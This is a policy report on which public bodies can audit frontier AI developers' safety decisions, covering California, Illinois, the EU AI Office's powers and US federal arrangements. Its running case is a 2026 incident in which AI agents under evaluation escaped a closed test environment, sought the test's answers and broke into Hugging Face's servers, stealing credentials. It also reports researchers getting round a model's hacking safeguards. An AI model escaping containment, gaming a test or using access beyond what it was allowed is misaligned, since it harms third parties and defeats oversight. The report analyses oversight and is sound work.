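# Which government bodies can audit frontier AI developers' safety decisions, and what limits their reach

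## What it takes to audit a safety decision

Frontier developers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. They mostly decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to train further, test, use internally or sell. Governments have begun to write rules about these decisions, and some public bodies now receive reports on them. Whether a public body can examine a particular decision using the company's own records depends on the body, the company and the kind of decision.

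A safety decision is a developer's choice to train, test, use internally, release, restrict or withdraw a model, or to change its own safety rules.

A decision about training can be a decision to pause it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

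Developers also choose to test models with safeguards removed. When OpenAI measures how well a model can hack, it switches off the filters that normally block hacking, because testers learn little about a model's ability if it refuses the task. One of these tests led to the July 2026 break-in at the company Hugging Face.

Developers can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent, which carries out long tasks by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use. An auditor would want to know what the reviewers could have seen in 24 hours. Anthropic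 did at least document the review's setup, findings and limitations in a section of the model's system card, which describes the model's tests.

Release decisions get the most attention. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because of its hacking ability. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the US government knew of the plan because OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed it.

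Auditors may also have to examine a developer's decision to rewrite its safety framework, the published rules it uses to assess and limit catastrophic risk. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original version Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic lists three further versions by 26 May, so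 anyone auditing a decision from that spring would first have to establish which version was in force when the decision was made.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The company had caught the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, but in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) it could not identify the model responsible.

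OpenAI also did not know at first that its own models had breached Hugging Face. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An internal alert on 19 July led its investigators to discover the link the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had caused the breach during an internal evaluation of hacking ability. The models had escaped a closed test environment and searched for the answers to the test.

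Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold in a version with safeguards. OpenAI first described the other as a "pre-release model", then a week later called it an internal-only research prototype that the company had never intended to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to this second model.

Hugging Face bore most of the harm. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) says the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. The agents also entered four accounts on other online services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Outside groups have since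 studied how the agents behaved, but the public account of what the research model was for depends on OpenAI's own statements.

### Audits, evaluations, requests and investigations

An auditor checks whether a decision followed the rules that applied to it and rested on adequate evidence, and must be someone who did not make the decision. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit more broadly, to cover the whole company. They define it as verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They have private auditors in mind, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise or the speed, but their definition also allows a public body to do the work if it can get that access.

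An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. It may supply evidence for an audit, but it doesn't examine the safety decision itself. ExploitGym, the evaluation that OpenAI was running in July, has 898 hacking tasks. One useful result is that 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident.

An auditor would be more interested in the timeline. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent get internet access that it should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, and on 7 July it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of the July response had not grasped the significance of the agents' earlier activity. OpenAI made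 at least two safety decisions here, to let a run continue and to resume the evaluations, and no score on ExploitGym could show whether either was sound. To judge them, an auditor would need to know what rule governed stopping a run, who had the authority to apply it, and what that person could have known at the time. OpenAI has since said that it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

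Brundage and colleagues think that people often rely too heavily on rigorous tests of a model in isolation. Risk comes from the software, the hardware and the company's governance acting together, and it can arise from a model that no customer ever uses. They want audits to cover internal use and how a company makes its safety decisions.

An information request is narrower than an audit. A public body asks a company for documents or answers, and the company supplies them, willingly or under compulsion. After the break-in, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed what officials would need to find out, including how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI answered many of these questions in its August account. But a company can answer every question and still have made a bad decision, so someone also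 has to judge the decision itself.

An enforcement investigation ends in a judgement about whether the company broke the law, which is a separate question from whether its safety decision was sound. Schneier, a security specialist, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on hacking. A prosecutor who took up that suggestion would look at the break-in and at what anyone at OpenAI had intended, and might never need to ask whether the evaluation should have resumed on 7 July. Investigations under laws written specially for AI can also leave the safety decision unexamined. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and make no materially false statements about doing so. If a company followed a weak framework and described it honestly, an investigator enforcing those duties would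 have little to object to, but an auditor could still find that the decision was based on thin evidence.

Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy illustrate a difficulty with auditing. If the best available tests cannot establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, an auditor cannot establish it either. The auditor can only check whether the decision-makers gathered the evidence they reasonably could and handled the uncertainty as their own rules required.

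### The public bodies that might do it

Several kinds of public body might try to look into a safety decision.

- A regulator, such as the European Union's AI Office, supervises companies under a particular law.
- A testing institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates models and advises government on what it finds.
- An attorney general is a government's chief legal officer and, in the American states, often the official who takes a company to court.
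- A legislature writes the laws and can hold inquiries of its own, with witnesses and documents.
- A public auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office or the UK National Audit Office, audits government itself, and so tends to meet a developer only where public money or a public programme is involved.

The labels are only approximate. In California and Illinois, the law gives much of the regulator's role to the state's emergency management agency, which is better known for responding to floods and fires. Illinois also uses private firms. Its new law is the first in the United States to require large developers to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

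### Five questions to ask of any body

Knowing what kind of body it is does not settle how far it can go. These questions do most of that work:

1. Does it have authority over this company?
2. Has a trigger made a duty apply?
3. Can it compel evidence?
4. May its staff see and share what they obtain?
5. Can it act on or publish what it finds?

Authority over a company usually depends on where it does business and how large it is. California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which a hundred thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would complete in about twelve days. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, such as publishing a safety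 framework. The text of California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below the computing threshold by splitting the work into stages. The New York State Senate's text of that state's amendment has the same definitions, and so does the Illinois law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

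Neither figure measures danger, and California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A numerical threshold is useful because a company can tell before it starts training which side it will be on. Outsiders can't tell as easily, because the developer holds the count of operations. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't give officials a figure to check against the statute.

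A trigger is the event or threshold that makes a legal duty apply, and a company can be under a body's authority without having triggered a particular duty. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a large enough training run, but it has to publish a report on the model only when it deploys it. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger the duty. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident", which all three state laws define identically, to the state. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in was one.

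Few public bodies can compel a developer to provide evidence. A statutory access power is a legal right, backed by a penalty, to obtain documents, testimony, premises or models. Without one, a public body learns only what the company chooses to tell it, as the White House did about Astra. A duty to report helps somewhat, but the reports can contain very little detail. California's reporting form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities often cannot know in advance which details they will need, so they need investigative powers to get them afterwards. Relying on voluntary disclosure also gives a distorted picture of which companies have had incidents. When KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared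 in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Other developers may have had escapes that they did not disclose.

Even a body that gets the evidence may have to restrict who sees it. Large developers in California send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. These restrictions are reasonable because the summaries can contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But the people best able to interpret them may work in a federal agency or a testing institute, and Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws stop officials from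 sharing the very material most relevant to national security.

Government bodies' powers to act on what they find vary as much as their access to information. In Illinois, the emergency management agency administers the law, but only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. An agency official who reads a troubling report would have to persuade the attorney general's office to act. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on critical safety incidents every year from January 2027, but it will anonymise and aggregate the information, so the public will not learn from the report which company made which decision.

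## Using the European Union's powers over model providers

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the office could only ask companies to cooperate. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

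The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Placing a model on the market means first making it available there. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the office has authority over both. However, PPC Land reports that enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025.

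Article 55 contains the duties closest to a safety decision, which apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, which could cause large-scale harm. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from intruders and report serious incidents, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. To examine OpenAI's decisions around the Hugging Face break-in, the AI Office would have to connect those decisions to one of these duties, and lawyers dispute whether the Act's research exclusion prevents that.

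### Dialogue and documents

The AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them a "first tool of choice". The Commission told companies that the dialogues would continue after August 2026, perhaps more intensively, and that the office might use its formal powers if the dialogues were not enough.

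Under the Act, the office may also open a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting access to its model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials can use this dialogue to ask about internal testing, safeguards and other internal procedures for reducing systemic risk. A rule on who may stop a dangerous test is one such procedure, so these questions can come close to the subject of an audit. The office doesn't have to open a dialogue, so a company can't insist on one to delay a request for access.

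Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to hand over the documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The Commission doesn't have to allege a breach first. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines.

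In the Hugging Face case, such a request could cover the monitoring alert of 27 June, the on-call staff's advice to let the run continue, and any notes OpenAI made when it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The Commission would have to explain why it needed these records to assess compliance with Article 55. A bigger difficulty is that people often make decisions like these in a call or a chat. If nobody recorded the reasons, the company can only reconstruct them after it knows how the decision turned out.

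Businesses that build a provider's model into their own products can complain to the AI Office, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an Article 91 request. Mondaq describes this as a right for those businesses, so being attacked by an AI agent doesn't by itself give a company the right to complain.

### The Code of Practice as a yardstick

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the AI Office a standard to judge documents against, which makes them easier to judge. Independent experts drafted the code, and the EU published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48.

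Signing the code is voluntary, but it affects how the office treats a company. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission promises in its guidelines to trust signatories more, while other providers can expect more requests and must give more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed when Christoph wrote in May.

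Officials can question a company's decision even when the company followed the code, because following the code doesn't prove that it obeyed the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to a recital in the regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

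The promise of more trust is harder to defend, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code before their models broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. In November, several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They proposed that the EU build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in evaluations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

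### Evaluating the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level from one of the most advanced models. In both cases it must first consult the Board, which is made up of member state representatives, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, can prompt an investigation of systemic risk by issuing a "qualified alert". At least a simple majority of the panel must support the alert, according to EUR-Lex. The office can also investigate systemic risk without an alert, because Article 92 allows such investigations "in particular" after one, although Christoph presents an alert as the only alternative to insufficient information as grounds for an investigation.

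The Commission's power of access is very broad. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets it request:

- use of the model through a programming interface or through the company's internal access;
- the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour;
- access to the computers that host the model;
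- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running.

The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. Otherwise, the company might learn which weaknesses the officials were looking for. The decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

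The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. That flexibility may be necessary, because the people who know a developer's models best have often worked for that developer. But it means the Commission will sometimes have to choose between expertise and independence.

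If the AI Office got this kind of access to OpenAI's research model, it could test how readily the model escapes a closed environment, and perhaps whether a better monitor would have caught it. It would learn much less about the decision to resume testing on 7 July, and officials would still need the company's records to examine that decision.

### Ordering changes and imposing fines

Under Article 93, the AI Office can request measures when it finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk. According to Christoph, the office can tell a provider to meet its obligations or reduce the risk, and in the most extreme case to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Here too, the office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

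The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Its implementing regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order that keeps a model off the market. These measures require urgency, a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. Keeping OpenAI's research model off the market would have had little effect, because the company never intended to release it. An order to improve containment would have been more useful, if the Act's duties covered the testing.

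The Commission can impose a fine when a provider has intentionally or negligently broken the Act's rules, failed to answer an Article 91 request, given incorrect or misleading information, withheld access to a model or ignored a measure under Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same ceiling for all of these: 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is

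0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion.

The €15 million alternative matters only for a company whose turnover is below €500 million. Freshfields, a law firm, reads "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group. On that reading, Google DeepMind's maximum fine would be based on the turnover of its parent company, Alphabet. Christoph puts 3% of that turnover at more than €9 billion.

Article 101(1) sets no lower ceiling for refusing information or access, so the provider in the example would risk up to €1.2 billion for refusing to hand over its records, the same as for breaking the safety rules. Christoph instead gives a ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which would limit the fine to €400 million, but those figures match Article 99(5), which concerns incorrect information about AI systems, as Mondaq explains. Under a 1% ceiling, a company that expected its documents to prove a serious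 breach might have found it cheaper to withhold them.

These are maximums, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Before it fines a provider, it must send its preliminary findings and allow the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. So it has until at least the middle of 2031 to fine a provider over the events of July 2026.

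### Questioning staff and entering premises

When European Commission officials investigate a model provider, they can obtain documents, written answers and access to the model. The Commission's implementing regulation gives them no power to enter the provider's offices or interview the people who made a decision. An auditor who wanted to know why OpenAI resumed its evaluations would probably start with those interviews.

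The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office powers of entry and questioning over AI systems, which are products such as chatbots, but not over the trained models they are built on. The office now exclusively supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert dates these powers from 2 August 2026, the same day as the office's separate powers over models.

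| What officials can do | Investigating a model | Investigating an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Require documents and information | Yes | Yes |
| Obtain technical access | Yes, including weights and source code | Yes, with explanations from the company |
| Enter business premises | No | Yes, if the premises are in the EU |
| Question staff | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order a company to preserve records | No specific power | Yes |
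| Impose daily penalties for obstruction | No specific power | Yes, up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The daily penalty could reach about €5.5 million for a company with €40 billion of annual turnover. The Commission is still writing some of the procedure for these cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules of 12 October, which the Commission planned to adopt before the end of the year.

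An inspection of a system might also produce evidence about the model inside it, because the Omnibus allows officials to use what they collect for any purpose of the AI Act. But they have to tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and they can enter only premises in the EU. If the AI Office inspected OpenAI over ChatGPT, it would struggle to justify questions about a research model that was never part of ChatGPT, and the staff who could answer them might be in California.

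Employees can still come forward themselves. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool. Whistleblowers might be the office's best source on an unrecorded decision, but an employee has to be willing to take the risk.

### The dispute over Mythos

Before August 2026 the AI Office depended on companies to offer access to their models. By May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had alarmed governments, but still had no access to it. OpenAI, meanwhile, volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier contrasted OpenAI's offer with the "good exchanges" with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK AI Security Institute had already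 tested Mythos directly.

It isn't clear that Anthropic refused anything. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, Regnier avoided the question. Regnier also gave few details of how the Commission would keep such a model secure, which a company might reasonably want to know before agreeing. According to White, Anthropic did answer questions in public on 14 July, when members of the European Parliament pressed one of its technical staff on the security of its products. The hearing also covered the US government's control over who may use frontier models.

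The Commission could now demand access under Article 92 and fine Anthropic for withholding it, but only after consulting the Board and establishing one of the two grounds. Anthropic might also have argued that it had not placed Mythos Preview on the EU market, because it had given the model only to selected partners.

### The first requests and what followed

An official said in late July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to Euronext. In Anthropic's case, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information a few weeks later.

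Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the Commission's information requests to 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote on LinkedIn about enforcing the Act. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but named no companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

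One set of requests covered the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The other covered copyright and summaries of training data. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies, which had neither published summaries nor joined the informal dialogues. Boursorama gives that figure for both sets combined. Neither gives the number of companies that had to answer the safety questions.

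The office gave its letters the confusing title "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a "simple request". Article 101 makes no such exception for models, so a provider that ignored an Article 91 request because of its title could be fined.

In October the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies behind the summer incidents, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office also had a legal reason to send the requests, because the first ground for an evaluation requires that information gathered under Article 91 has proved insufficient, and documents that a company volunteers don't obviously count. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the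 office's first requests to the most advanced providers had asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changed practices is the closest the Commission is publicly known to have come to auditing a safety decision, although it concerns what the companies did after the incidents. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that both companies had replied by 24 November.

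On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources thought the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Its position was the same two days later, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

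The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its powers to request information, evaluate models and require measures before it opens formal proceedings. Opening proceedings would start the process that can end in a fine, but it wouldn't give officials any new way to obtain evidence.

### Staff, expertise and distance

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and thought the pool of independent evaluators qualified to test them was even smaller. Pour Demain, a non-profit that also backed the November open letter, has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

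A recital in the Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the office adequate money and equipment and enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But recitals explain a law and do not bind anyone by themselves, and this one does not change the EU's budget process. The same law gave the office much more to do. It must now supervise AI systems across the largest platforms, take responsibility for assessing some high-risk systems before they reach the market, and tell national authorities within four months whether it will act on their requests. It can recover costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but only after it has done the work.

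The Commission has begun to build its own expertise. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is preparing secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. These environments would partly address the security concern raised in the Mythos talks and would help officials check a provider's test results, which they cannot do from documents alone.

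The AI Office can demand records that a company keeps in San Francisco, but it can't send inspectors there to look for records the company leaves out. It can threaten the company's European business through a fine based on worldwide turnover or an order to withdraw a model, which gives a developer with many European customers a strong reason to cooperate. Using such threats also makes each case a matter of foreign policy, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal probes to raise tensions further.

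### Strong powers, cautiously used

Christoph counts the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. This seems right for access to models. Few regulators could get a frontier developer's weights, source code and employee-level access under threat of a fine of more than a billion euros. The powers are weaker for finding out how a company reached a decision, because the office can't question the people involved or search for their messages.

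The worry that the Commission will be too cautious comes partly from its stated preference for dialogue. Christoph warned in May that if the first dialogues produced only vague assurances, providers would conclude that the office was unwilling to confront them. The November open letter asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Virkkunen has said that the Commission is ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

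The first four months don't settle the argument. The office sent its first requests about three weeks after it gained the power to do so, which is hardly timid. Christoph compares its pace with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would be about as quick. The Commission could have gone further sooner, since it can evaluate a model for systemic risk without waiting for a company's documents to prove inadequate. But it was right to begin with documents, because the main questions about July are what OpenAI's staff knew and who approved the restart. It is more open to criticism over what happens next, because without more staff and its own means of testing, it won't be able to check much of what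 OpenAI and Anthropic tell it.

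## Using United States federal powers

No federal law gives a US agency a general right to examine a frontier developer's safety decisions. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law, which exists mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. It did so about a day after officials heard that researchers had got round one model's safeguards. Other federal bodies could use consumer, securities and defence law in a similar way. The federal arrangements designed for frontier models are all voluntary, at least on paper.

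### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026.

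The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. The evaluators look for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks.

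A developer can decline to submit a model for testing, or leave the agreement, and still release the model. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* explains that CAISI can't subpoena documents or delay a release, because no statute requires testing before release and no regulation lets the centre enforce it. Congress would have to grant these powers, since an agency can't create them for itself by signing an agreement.

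OpenAI could have offered to let CAISI evaluate the research model that broke into Hugging Face. But the results, like those of an evaluation by the EU's AI Office, wouldn't have shown why the on-call staff let a run continue on 27 June.

CAISI has also had an unstable year. The White House pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days, apparently because Burns had worked at Anthropic. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the next director resigned after a few months and that the centre, which has a budget of $10 million a year, has stopped publishing its regular assessments. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear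 that the White House could alter or suppress findings. The concern is greater now that the White House takes part in release decisions, because its own testers may have to assess a model it wants to approve or block.

The centre has at least helped to write a standard for decisions like OpenAI's. On 16 October, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency in publishing ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them as voluntary. They include assessing the risks before an evaluation, and starting or resuming it only when the company's leaders are satisfied. They also cover near misses, which might include the agent that got unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in May. An auditor could use the practices to judge later decisions, but it would be unfair to apply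 them to OpenAI's July restart, which came three months earlier.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed an order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director uses it to decide which of them count as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer may:

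- ask whether a model under development is a covered one;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- help to choose the partners that get the model early.

The order disclaims any power to create mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. It also gives CAISI no named role, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell Axios why. The agencies must still consult the department through CAISI's parent institute. The administration finished the framework in early August but kept it secret.

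The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Another gap is that the 30 days are counted back from a planned release. OpenAI never planned to release its research model, so the 30 days would have had no start date. The company could have asked the NSA to classify the model, but it was not required to.

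### How the Commerce Department stopped Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

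On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

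The main evidence was Amazon's report that researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, describing this as giving users a working cyber weapon. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking ability of the stronger model.

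Anthropic disagreed, and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with the report could repeat the test. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who also thought the government's response was out of proportion to what the report contained.

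It is hard to tell what other analysis the officials had. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards for Fable and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts could both be true, since strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability, but they make the government's decision almost as hard to audit as a company's.

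### What the order required, and on what authority

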